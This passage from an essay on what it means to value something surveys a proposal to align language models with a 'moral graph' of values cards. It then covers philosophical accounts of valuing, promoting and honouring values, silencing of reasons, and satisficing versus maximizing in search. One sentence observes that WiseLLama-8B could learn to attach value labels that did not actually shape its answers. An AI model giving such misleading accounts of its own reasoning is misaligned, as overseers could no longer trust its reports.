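They propose two ways to get the score. In one, developers generate several answers to a user's message, identify the context and look up the highest-ranked card for it. People or another language model then rate how well each answer follows the card, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the other, developers write an answer for every card that applies and rank the answers by the cards' positions in the graph. They then train a separate model to reproduce this ranking and use it to score new answers. The context can change during a conversation, so a different card would apply if the user started to panic.

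Klingefjord and colleagues expect that tying each value to a context will limit how far training pushes it. But the score also depends on what a rater can judge. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A text-only chatbot can't see the user's eyes, so the rater would have to reward answers that sound likely to produce such moments. The researchers acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

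They didn't train a model for the paper, but wrote that they were already fine-tuning one on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In 2023 they had planned a graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from all over the world. Nobody appears to have published a larger moral graph, a model trained on one, or an independent replication of the study. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which runs to February 2026, includes no announcement of such a graph or model.

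The closest thing is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model that Edelman and Klingefjord released in 2024 without a paper. Its training examples contain attention policies, but these came from a language model reasoning about what would be important to attend to in each user's situation, not from the 500 Americans. WiseLLama-8B also labels parts of its answers with the consideration that supposedly inspired them, but a model could learn to add a suitable label even if the consideration didn't affect the answer.

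In *Wise AI*, an appeal for money to train such a model, Klingefjord had warned that a moral graph might need to be bigger than the team expected before it improved on existing methods. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether the process could scale to larger and more diverse populations. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, published in February 2026, Klingefjord wrote that researchers still don't know how to tell when a model has integrity, by which he means that it acts consistently on its values.

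## Valuing as treating considerations as reasons

Two people can notice that a restaurant is quiet, but only one may count this in its favour. To know what someone values, we need to know both what she notices and what she does with it. Several philosophers think that valuing something means treating certain considerations as reasons, and that this differs from wanting there to be as much of it as possible.

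### Cream cakes, friends and fire alarms

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Charles Taylor imagines a man who struggles to resist rich cream cakes. The man might give them up only because eating too many makes him fat and spoils other things he wants to enjoy. If someone invented a pill that cancelled these effects, he would happily start again. But he might instead give them up because he thinks it degrading to be a slave to his appetite. The pill would then make no difference, because he objects to the craving itself.

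Taylor calls it strong evaluation when people judge their own desires as noble or base, or as deep or shallow. In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough to make it good, and people give it up only for something they want more. A decision theorist can correctly represent a strong evaluator as ranking a dignified life above a life of cake, but the ranking doesn't show that the evaluator refuses to count the craving as a reason to eat the cake at all.

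In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that someone has a desire in the "directed-attention sense" if her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. She can have such a desire without adopting it, whereas people adopt Edelman's attention policies. For example, she might keep thinking about the features of a new phone while judging that she has no good reason to buy it.

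Scanlon holds that valuing something involves taking oneself to have reasons, which can be of many kinds. A woman who values friendship sees reasons to be loyal to her friends, take an interest in their lives and spend time with them. She may also see some reason to help other people make friends, but this is less central. Scanlon remarks that betraying one friend to make several new ones would hardly show how much someone valued friendship.

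A person can act because of a consideration without treating it as a reason. Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* describes someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and he leaves because of it, but in his panic he doesn't register that it justifies leaving. Many philosophers conclude that to act for a reason, a person must take it to be one. Silverstein thinks people may sometimes respond to what justifies an action without thinking of it as a justification. If so, Carla, who is so good at being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it, can still be acting for reasons.

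### Policies about what counts

Michael Bratman's account is the closest of these to Edelman's, because he too thinks of valuing as a kind of policy. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he writes that a person values something when she has a policy of treating it as "a justifying consideration" in the reasoning that leads her to act. She can judge that opera, chess and gardening are all good but value only gardening, because it is the only one she takes into account when she plans her weekends.

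Edelman's policies cover what a person looks for, and Bratman's cover what she does with it once she finds it. She could have one kind of policy without the other. For example, she might count a friend's loneliness as a strong reason to visit but never look for signs of it.

Bratman developed the idea in *Valuing and the Will* (2000), mainly in terms of how much weight a person gives to each consideration. Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013) illustrates this with a hiring committee, which might decide to give a candidate's research area a great deal of weight, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore the candidate's current rank. Millgram points out that a policy could also rank one consideration lexically above another. If the committee ranked teaching above research this way, research would matter only in choosing between candidates who taught equally well.

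Bratman's account is compatible with maximizing. If a hiring committee gave every consideration a numerical weight, added up the results and hired the top scorer, it would be maximizing a quantity defined by its own policy. Bratman adds an explanation of why the weights belong to the agent, and why she should sometimes keep her policies when her preferences change.

Bratman's example is a diner who enjoys wine but also wants to work after dinner. She has a policy of drinking only one glass, because a second ruins her evening's work. Halfway through dinner, she briefly ranks two glasses above one, just this once. On a common view of rationality, she should do what she now ranks highest. He thinks she can rationally refuse. Her policy organizes her thought and action over time, so it has a better claim than a passing preference to represent where she stands. She also knows she would regret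 the second glass and be glad to have refused it. But he rejects "policy worship", the view that an earlier policy should normally override what someone now prefers.

### When neither option is better

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind. Each decision reflects something he values, and he doesn't think either value outweighs the other. Bratman thinks the young man still loses some control over his life as a whole by switching, because his decisions no longer fit together as parts of one plan.

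Taylor had used the same story against Sartre, who thought the young man had to create his values by choosing. Taylor replied that if this were true, the young man could escape the dilemma by deciding that his mother had no claim on him.

Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) suggests why such a choice might not come down to adding up weights. It compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. If they were, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, and it isn't clear that he would be. No single scale fits these judgements, since raising one of two equal numbers makes it the larger.

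Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and calls them "on a par". She imagines a painter, Talentlessi, who is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, and then improves him in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. No small step, she argues, could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. Her argument resembles the old puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, so it may prove too much. Broome thinks such cases are just vague, and that it is indeterminate which of the two is better.

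If Chang is right, reasonable preferences can be incomplete, and no utility function can represent incomplete preferences. People with such preferences can still maximize, in the sense of choosing an option that no other option beats. If the young man's options are on a par, he maximizes whether he stays or goes. Parity leaves more choices open, and some of those could be extreme.

### Breaking one promise so that others keep five

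Scanlon's remark about betraying a friend illustrates a more general disagreement. In *Consequentialism* (1991), Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting a value means acting so that there is more of it overall, while honouring it means exemplifying it in one's own actions, even if this results in less of it overall.

Suppose Tom once broke his word to his brother, who never spoke to him again, and Lena has promised Tom to keep this secret. Five of her friends are each about to break a promise of about the same importance, and only Tom's story would persuade them not to. Telling it would break her one promise but lead her friends to keep their five, so she should tell it if she is to promote promise-keeping and keep quiet if she is to honour it.

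The promoter argues that if a broken promise is bad, then five are worse than one, and someone who really cared about promises would want fewer of them broken. Lena's silence could look like concern for her own moral purity. Pettit adds that nearly everyone thinks people should promote some values, such as prosperity or the safety of nuclear power stations. Those who want to honour other values therefore need two ways of responding to value and an account of when to use each, while the promoter needs only one way.

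Lena can reply that she is thinking about Tom, not about keeping her own hands clean. She promised Tom, so he has a claim on her that the people her friends promised don't have. The promise gave her a reason to keep his secret, not a general reason to increase the number of kept promises. That is why most people who value promises would not praise her for telling the story. A theory with only one way of responding to value is simpler, but that doesn't make it better if it misdescribes what a promise is.

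I find this reply convincing for five promises, but less so for five thousand, or if someone's life depended on the story. Most people who believe in honouring values make exceptions when the stakes are high enough. They then have to say how high, which looks a lot like weighing. The two responses can be hard to separate, since acting kindly may be the best way to promote kindness, and a promoter can try to restate Lena's view by giving special weight to her own promises.

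Honouring a value is less demanding than promoting it in one respect. Once Lena has kept Tom's secret, she has done all that her promise requires, whereas someone who promotes promise-keeping could always do more, even spy on people to make sure they keep their word. But honouring a value can be extreme too. Kant argued that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding.

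### Learning what to see

Lena can keep her promise only if she notices that telling the story would break it, and people often miss such things in the middle of a good conversation. The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that moral philosophers had neglected this kind of noticing. In her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, she complains that they make morality look like a visit to a shop, where a customer objectively inspects the goods and then freely chooses.

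Murdoch's main example is a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, unpolished, rude and tiresomely juvenile, but always behaves beautifully towards her. Later, M tells herself that she may be snobbish, and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. We can suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that only M's mind has changed. Murdoch thinks M has still done something morally worthwhile.

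Iris Murdoch borrows the word "attention" from Simone Weil to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She argues that people can choose only within the world they see, and that they build up their view of it gradually, so by the moment of decision "most of the business of choosing is already over". Edelman makes a similar point with his example of a witty speaker.

An attention policy, though, specifies in advance what to look for. If M had adopted a policy of watching for bad manners, she would probably have gone on finding them. Attending to D herself helped, and it changed the concepts M used to describe her. A change like M's is also difficult to detect from outside, because M treats D exactly as she did before.

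Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, gives rules a larger role. In an example from her essay collection *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and wants to help. He notices that someone needs help but misses the signs of a burglary.

Kant thought people should test the principle they plan to act on. Herman points out that the test is useful only if they have already described their situation in morally relevant terms. For example, "help people with heavy loads" passes the test easily, but "help burglars" doesn't. She thinks people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up, which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. These rules don't settle what to do. A child who has learned that it matters whether something belongs to someone else still has to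 work out whether to borrow it in an emergency.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that rules could capture what a good person sees. He compares virtue to perception. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. She need only think of her actions as the thing to do, not as kind. To act rightly, she must be sensitive to people's rights as well as gentle with their feelings, because a decision that upsets one person may be one that another has a right to. McDowell therefore concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others.

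McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knows about both, but she sees the trouble as salient, meaning it stands out as the fact to act on. She couldn't have reached this view by ranking friends above parties in advance, since on another evening the friend might be fine on his own. McDowell thinks any such ranking would sometimes lead to choices that even the person who drew it up would reject.

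### Silencing and very low scores

McDowell thinks that when the friend's trouble stands out in this way to a fully virtuous person, the friend's need silences the attractions of the party, so that they give her no reason at all to go. Another possibility is that they still give her a reason to go, but she judges that her friend's need outweighs it.

He argues for this from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. A self-controlled soldier wants to run away but stands his ground. A courageous soldier also values his life, but has no such struggle. If the courageous soldier counted the danger as a reason to run, he would presumably feel some inclination to run, and then he would differ from the other man only in having more self-control.

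The soldier still sees the danger, as Vigani (2019) emphasizes in *Virtuous Construal*, a defence of McDowell's view. He can treat it as a reason to keep his head down, for instance, but not as a reason to desert.

Vigani gives the example of a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. The woman behind him picks it up and gives it back. Suppose she puts a low weight on money, so that returning lost money is worth 1,000 points to her and each dollar she could keep is worth a thousandth of a point. She returns the hundred dollars, but she would keep anything over a million dollars. A lower weight would raise that threshold, but as long as each dollar is worth something to her, enough dollars will outweigh honesty.

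McDowell also rejects ranking honesty lexically above money, though that would keep her from having a price. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug 2022) quotes an earlier paper in which McDowell denies that virtue's demands are weighed with other reasons, even "on a scale which always tips on their side".

| | Low weight on money | Honesty ranked above money | Honesty silences money |
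|---|---|---|---|
| Does she return $100? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does she return $10 million? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she count the money as a reason to keep it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Her choices are the same in the last two columns, so silencing isn't the only way to rule out dishonest options, whatever their benefits. But if she counts ten million dollars as a reason to keep the money, she has a motive to persuade herself that keeping it wouldn't be dishonest, a motive she wouldn't have if honesty silenced that reason.

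A lexical ranking also conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose she most prefers returning the money and getting a reward, then returning it without one, then keeping it. If honesty always comes first, she will rank any lottery between the best and worst outcomes below the middle one, however small the chance of dishonesty. If she applied this ranking to everything she did, it would paralyse her, since nearly any plan has some small chance of ending in a lie. McDowell avoids the problem by limiting silencing to situations in which virtue clearly requires something. Vigani notes that in other situations a virtuous person can weigh reasons like anyone else.

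### Emergencies and losses

Silencing still seems wrong in emergencies. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way she sees a child fall into a river. If her promise silenced every reason to be late, she would keep walking.

McDowell answers this in a footnote by dividing the explanation of a virtuous action into two stages. In the first, the person takes in all the facts that could give her a reason and arrives at a view of what the situation requires. Whether courage requires facing a risk, for example, depends partly on how grave the risk is compared with the importance of what she could achieve by facing it. The requirement silences the reasons against it only in the second stage. The woman's promise doesn't silence the child's danger, because once a child is drowning she is no longer required to be on time.

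This handles the emergency, but it makes silencing a weaker safeguard than it first seemed. If a large enough benefit can prevent a requirement from arising, it can keep open an option that silencing would have ruled out. McDowell would say that saving a child is the right kind of thing to change what honesty or loyalty requires, and that ten million dollars for oneself is not. I think that's true, but it is a judgement about particular cases, and he denies that anyone could write down a rule for making it. Silencing therefore protects someone from temptation only if she has already made that judgement well.

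Critics also object that virtue can require real losses. Vigani quotes Jeffrey Seidman's example of a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. McDowell holds that a sacrifice that virtue requires isn't a genuine loss. Seidman asks why, in that case, the shopkeeper struggled so hard to keep the business. He argues that "the lesser of two losses is still a loss," though he grants that dishonesty would be worse.

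Vigani replies that McDowell doesn't deny the value of health, life or a family business. On Vigani's reading, he means that giving them up when virtue requires it is no loss in the kind of worth that matters most to a virtuous person. This makes the view less cold, but it strains the word "loss".

One could instead say that the shopkeeper grieves for his business but gives its loss no weight as a reason for fraud. Haug doubts that this compromise is stable. He agrees with the critics that silencing is the wrong ideal for human beings, but argues that someone who feels what he loses by being honest will probably feel some temptation too. The difference between virtue and self-control would then be a matter of degree. That is a problem for Aristotle's distinction, but a tempted shopkeeper who never commits fraud makes the same choices as one who feels no temptation.

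### How to tell seeing from imagining

If virtue is a kind of perception, it must be possible to get things wrong. M might have come to think well of D out of fairness, or because she couldn't bear to think that her son had made a mistake. Murdoch admits that some people would say M was deluding herself, and M might not be able to tell whether her picture of D had become more accurate or only kinder.

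McDowell thinks that a rule would help less than it seems to in settling the matter, and borrows an example from Wittgenstein. We teach someone to add 2 each time, and he does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Neither his earlier answers nor his saying "I'm adding 2" ruled this out. We are confident that people won't do this because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and the rule depends on that shared sense as much as moral judgement does.

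But people agree far more about arithmetic than about morals. McDowell concedes that mathematics has no hard cases like those in morals, where one person is left saying "But don't you see?" to another. She can describe the situation again or explain why a concept matters, and sometimes this works, but none of her arguments compels agreement. He denies that people can decide who is right from a neutral standpoint outside moral practice. He thinks this should make them humble, since selfish fantasy easily distorts what they see.

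That leaves only partial checks. Murdoch says M could get help from someone who also knows D and who describes people in a way M can understand. If D is still alive, M can also see whether D later behaves as one would expect of a spontaneous person or of a rude one. These checks would catch some mistakes, but not those M shares with everyone she asks.

### Wrong all the way down

Bratman's account also needs some way to correct mistakes. Millgram treats it as the best version of the common view that consistent long-term policies unify a healthy agent. Roughly, Bratman thinks that because these policies unify a person over time, they determine which desires and actions are really her own. Millgram says this step needs an argument. Someone might spend years of idle afternoons working out a policy for how he would give away a fortune. The fantasy helps to unify him over time, but it doesn't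 represent what he really thinks.

His main objection concerns people whose circumstances change in ways they couldn't have foreseen. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, not basing major decisions on outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of his career. The professor loses his job and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him things will get better, and the rumours are about what happens to people after their arrest.

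The professor should drop his policies and flee. Millgram argues that Bratman can't explain how this would be the professor's own decision, because it doesn't follow from any of his policies. Yet if he did flee, we would say he was finally thinking for himself. On Bratman's view, people can revise their policies one at a time in light of the others, but they can't discover that they were also wrong about what counts as a good reason to change their minds.

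Philosophers often respond by suggesting a policy that would have covered the case, such as stopping to look around in an emergency. Millgram answers that nobody can think carefully in advance about circumstances they can't anticipate, so a policy that covered everything would be thoughtless. He adds that AI researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligent behaviour from rules with fixed triggers, and gave up. In his view, human lives come in segments, such as a stable job or social role. Policies work well within a segment, but people need some other kind of thinking to move from one segment to the next.

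Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, calls this "a deep challenge". He has a partial defence, since he offers his account as one model of self-government without claiming it is the only one. But the objection also applies to attention policies. The professor needed to take seriously things he had a policy of ignoring. M did something similar when she decided to look again at a woman she had already made up her mind about.

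### The fanatic

An inquisitor might search every conversation for heresy, treat each sign of it as a reason to act, and never reconsider. He doesn't count a prisoner's screams as a reason to stop. By Bratman's definition he values doctrinal purity, and by Edelman's it may well be one of his values, just as humiliating people can be.

McDowell and Murdoch can both deny that he is an example of what they admire. For McDowell, a virtuous person's sensitivity gets things right, and it must include kindness and fairness as well as devotion. Murdoch uses "looking" as the neutral term and reserves "attention" for looking that is just and loving. She knows that people easily build coherent but false pictures of the world, and warns that "a smart set of concepts" can be an efficient instrument of corruption.

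These replies exclude the inquisitor by requiring him to see correctly. That is reasonable in an account of virtue, but the exclusion then depends on his perception being correct and broad enough, and a policy of noticing guarantees neither. The inquisitor also thinks he sees correctly. Millgram observes that well-developed ideologies usually include general methods for dismissing any reason against them, so the inquisitor can explain away whatever his critics point out. He might, for instance, take the prisoner's screams as proof that the devil is losing.

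Vigani suggests that silencing may not be exclusive to the virtuous, and in the inquisitor it makes matters worse. If he weighed purity against suffering and gave suffering even a very small weight, enough suffering would outweigh purity and he would stop. If purity silences suffering, no amount of suffering will stop him.

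## Satisficing and the limits of search

An attention policy specifies what to look for, but not how long to keep looking. The woman choosing a restaurant for her old friend could still be reading reviews of the city's quiet places when her friend's train arrives, so at some point she has to stop and pick one.

The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for searching until an option meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, and then taking that option. Economists still disagree about whether satisficing is a real alternative to maximizing or only a form of maximizing in which searching takes time or other resources.

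### A house seller and a hungry animal

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), complained that nobody could do the calculations that economists attributed to people. A maximizer has to know all her options, what could follow from each, and how she ranks every result. Simon wanted a procedure people could follow, so he separated the options that exist from those a person considers, and let her sort results into just two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

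Simon's main example is a man selling a house who has decided to take the first offer of at least $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer more. Simon uses this to answer the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. The seller may never have both offers to choose between.

The aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find, and if they are hard to find, it falls until an option meets it. Someone who keeps failing can also widen the search, and Simon thought more persistent people would search more widely and lower their standards less. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options in the problem and tried to invent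 safer ones.

A satisficer can have several standards at once. Someone comparing jobs might set minimums for salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, and take the first job that meets all four. She never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. This suits people whose values don't fit on one scale, although it wouldn't help Sartre's young man, who can't both stay with his mother and fight.

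In a companion paper of 1956, Simon asked how simple an animal's way of choosing could be if the animal still had to survive. He imagined one that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some, then walks over and eats. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, each step brings 1,000 new places into view, and the animal can last 100 steps between meals. It will see 100,000 places before it starves, so its chance of finding nothing is about 1 in 22,000. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever it will run out of first, without comparing the value of the two. The same animal would soon die where food was much scarcer, so whether such a simple rule works depends on where the animal lives.

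Because a satisficer takes the first option that meets her standard, her choice depends heavily on the order in which she finds options. A maximizer who examines a whole list makes the same choice whether she starts at the top or the bottom, unless the best options tie. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which chess players consider moves. The house seller gets offers in whatever order buyers happen to call, but the order in which the restaurant-goer finds options depends largely on what she is looking for.

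Simon had seen how much this can matter when he studied playgrounds in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials agreed on the aims of the recreation programme but kept arguing about how to divide the money. As he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the public works official saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation official saw a place where children could play together, helped by adults. Simon and a colleague later studied how business executives read a company case study. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, and manufacturing executives thought it had a problem with its internal organization.

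### When the order of noticing decides

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory in which choice depends on the order in which a person notices features. She picks one feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. She repeats this with other features until one option is left.

Suppose one restaurant is quiet and nearby, a second is nearby and cheap, and a third is cheap and quiet. If a diner thinks of noise and then distance, she goes to the first. If she thinks of price and then distance, she goes to the second, and if she thinks of noise and then price, she goes to the third. Her choice can change without any change in the restaurants or her opinion of them.

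Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, work through an older example about records. A shopper choosing between a Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite takes the Beethoven 55% of the time. The shop then adds another, equally good recording of the same symphony. If she chose in proportion to a fixed score for each record, her chance of buying the Debussy would fall from 45% to 29%. More likely, she first decides between Beethoven and Debussy, and then between the recordings. In that case, as Tversky's rule predicts, the Debussy stays at 45% and each Beethoven drops to about 27%, which makes the Debussy the most popular of the three.

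Anyone who controls which features come up can control the choice. Tversky described a television advertisement for a school of computer programming, in which an announcer puts two dozen eggs and a walnut on a table to represent the local schools. He asks reasonable questions that the advertiser has chosen, such as how many of the schools have a particular facility or help with finding jobs, and removes some eggs after each one. Eventually only the walnut is left, and the announcer cracks it open to reveal the name of the advertised school.

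Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects can be described as maximizing. If the appeal of each feature varies randomly in a certain way from one occasion to the next, a shopper who always uses the most appealing remaining feature will choose with exactly the probabilities in Tversky's theory. She maximizes over features rather than records. But "appeal" here measures only how likely she is to use a feature. It could be high because the feature matters to her or because she has just walked past a poster, so the result doesn't imply that she attends to whatever would do her the most good.

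Take-the-best is a similar rule for judging facts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) on questions about which of two German cities is larger. Someone who has heard of only one city picks that one. If she has heard of both, she checks clues in order, starting with the one that is most often right. The clues include whether each city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. She stops at the first clue that favours either city, choosing that city. In computer simulations, the rule did at least as well as methods that weigh all the clues together, such as multiple regression.

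Critics point out that somebody has to put the clues in order, which can take a lot of work. For cities, one can check each clue against a table of populations, but no such table exists for values. Someone deciding whether to consider her friend's comfort or the bill first can't look up which has more often led to the right restaurant unless she already has a standard for what makes a restaurant right.

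### Searching until it stops paying

In 1961 the economist George Stigler described people who shop around for a used car until another visit to a dealer would cost more than it was likely to save. On this view, a satisficer is a maximizer who includes the cost of searching in the calculation.

The mathematics is short. Suppose each option has a value X, drawn independently from a distribution that the searcher knows, and each look costs her the same amount. She already has an option worth z. If she looks once more and finds something better, she gains X − z. If not, she keeps what she has and gains nothing. Her average gain from another look is therefore E[max(X − z, 0)], where E means the average over everything she might find. She should keep looking while this is more than the cost and stop when it is less. The stopping level is the z at which the two are equal:

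cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

A searcher doesn't need to plan more than one look ahead. The best option she has found can never get worse, so if one more look isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later.

If values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the chance that the next option beats z is (100 − z)/100, and it then beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives

cost = (100 − z)² / 200

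If a look costs 2, then (100 − z)² = 400 and z = 80. If a look costs 0.02, then (100 − z)² = 4 and z = 98.

| | Each look costs 2 | Each look costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping level | 80 | 98 |
| Average number of looks | 5 | 50 |
| Average value of the option she takes | 90 | 99 |
| Average total cost of looking | 10 | 1 |

From the outside, this woman is satisficing. She takes the first option that reaches her aspiration level and never learns what else was available. In *Satisficing* (1975), Radner calls it a well-known result that this is the best policy in some search problems, but adds that in some other fairly simple and plausible ones, the best policy can't be described by an aspiration level.

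Simon knew about this argument early. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he works out the best price for the house seller to hold out for each day, which is the price the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day. But the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate it. Simon thought that a real seller would start high, watch what people offered, and adjust. In his Nobel lecture he complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". If a problem is too complicated for someone to find the best option, she probably can't work out the best amount of searching either.

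She could search for a good way of searching, but that would take effort too. Radner points out that this leads to a regress, and that at some level it stops being useful to assume people search in the best possible way. He prefers to start with common habits and work out what happens to people who have them.

A manager who "puts out fires" always works on whatever is going worst. In Radner's model, each activity tends to improve while the manager attends to it and to decline while she doesn't. Suppose an activity gains 3 points on average in a week when she works on it and loses 1 in a week when she doesn't. Each activity then needs a quarter of her time to stay level. With three activities, putting out fires makes each grow by about a third of a point a week. With five, she can't keep them all going, however she divides her time. Radner reports that if any way of dividing her effort gives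 her a chance of keeping every activity above zero forever, then putting out fires does too.

This attention policy works without anyone calculating the value of attention. The result concerns whether the manager has a chance of surviving, not how good that chance is, so another policy might make survival more likely. She also needs to know which activity is going worst, which requires measuring all the activities on the same scale.

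Even if Simon is right that people can't calculate z, we can still use the formula to predict what happens when the cost of searching falls. Cutting the cost of each look to a hundredth raises the stopping level from 80 to 98, close to the best option that exists. Other distributions may have no best option. Suppose values average 50 but follow an exponential distribution, where very high values are rare but always possible. The same cut then raises the stopping level from about 161 to 391, and it would keep rising without limit as the cost approached zero. Someone who settles for "good enough" only because of the cost of searching will therefore act more like a maximizer as that cost falls. Search cost gives a computer that can check a million options a second little reason to stop at the first decent one.

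A constitutive attention policy doesn't depend on how hard it is to search. The woman looks for intimacy because of what she thinks an evening with an old friend should be, and she would still look for it if an app made it effortless to search every restaurant.

But her reason for looking for intimacy doesn't give her a reason to stop looking. With the free app, she could rank ten thousand restaurants by how intimate they are and pick the first. To defend stopping in the same way, she would have to think that stopping was itself part of the value. That is sometimes plausible. A man who kept comparing his wife with every other woman he could find online would be a worse husband, even if the comparisons took no time and she always won. It is less plausible for restaurants, because comparing a few hundred more wouldn't harm the friendship.

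### Having enough

The philosopher Michael Slote gave a different defence of stopping in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He describes someone at work in the middle of the afternoon who had a good lunch and isn't hungry. She would enjoy a snack, and there is a fridge full of free ones next to her desk. She isn't on a diet or too busy to get up, but she feels fine as she is and doesn't take one. Slote thinks she is being perfectly reasonable, even though she could easily have had a slightly better afternoon.

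A decision theorist can say that the person who turned down the snack preferred not to have it, and so maximized her utility after all. But Slote's claim is about her well-being, which a utility function that represents her preferences needn't match. Someone can consistently maximize utility in this sense while passing up some well-being. Slote disagrees with people who think it is irrational to turn down an improvement to one's own life that could be had without sacrifice.

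Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in 1984, accepted that people can sensibly stop searching early, but not that someone could rationally take the worse of two options when she had found both and knew which was better. Whatever she liked about the worse option would seem to be a stronger reason for taking the better one.

Slote applied the idea to morality as well. In his example, the manager of a resort hotel finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside and offers them a free cabin for the night. He gives them the first suitable one instead of going through the whole list of vacant cabins to find the best. Most people would call him kind and wouldn't accuse him of doing too little.

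In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objects that if an act is permissible whenever its outcome is good enough, people are permitted to go out of their way to make things worse. Suppose the hotel's clerk has already given the family the key to a large cabin with a view. The manager walks over in the rain, takes it back, and gives them the key to a small, dark cabin that is also good enough. The swap helps nobody, including the manager, but a rule that requires only a good enough outcome permits it.

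One reply is to let people fall short of the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice from them. The manager couldn't then justify the swap, because leaving the family alone was easier. Bradley argues that versions of this reply also fail, because they still let people prevent good outcomes in unacceptable ways to spare themselves a sacrifice.

In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell applies the standard of "good enough" to effort instead of outcomes. On his view, people must exert a reasonable amount of willpower and do as much good as they can with it. The manager needn't check every cabin, because that would take more effort than anyone can demand of him. But he must not swap the keys, because he could do better with no more effort. This handles the case well, though someone still has to decide how much effort is reasonable.

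A simpler explanation of why the two managers seem so different is that the first never learned which cabin was best, while the second knew that the family would be happier in the large one, and so had noticed a reason to leave them there and none to move them. Satisficing is easy to defend as a rule for when to stop looking, but much harder to defend as a reason to ignore something already seen. If that is right, it also becomes harder to defend as search gets easier, because a manager who can see all the cabins at a glance is always in the second manager's position. Slote's office worker remains an exception, perhaps because skipping the snack deprives nobody else.

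### What comes to mind

Simon's seller waits for offers, but people usually have to think of options for themselves. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on how people do this. The researchers suspected that people use two kinds of value. One is a cached value, a rough average of how good something has been in the past, such as "steak is good". The other takes account of the present situation, such as whether tonight's guest is a vegetarian. Cached values are quick to look up, so people might use them to think of a few options and then compare only those more carefully.

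A simulation illustrates why this could be sensible. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation takes 1 unit, carrying one out takes 25, and looking up cached values takes none. If the agent evaluates every action, it finds the best one but has time to do it only once. If it relies only on cached values, it can act 41 times, but often badly. When the cached values were an imperfect guide, agents earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions each time.

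To tell the two kinds of value apart in people, the researchers needed situations where the two conflict. They asked 202 people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food they had thought of, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

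People mostly thought of foods they liked. Across the 185 participants analysed, 66% of the foods that came to mind scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the foods people finally chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% scored below it. Once a food had come to mind, how much someone generally liked it no longer made them more likely to choose it. A later version also asked how often people ate each food, and liking predicted what came to mind better than habit did.

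People had to remember what they had thought of, and the researchers had to make assumptions about the foods that nobody mentioned. The next experiments avoided the second problem by using the twelve months of the year. Participants first learned to associate each month with a number of points, from 1 to 12, by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. The researchers then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and explained that the points had nothing to do with this task.

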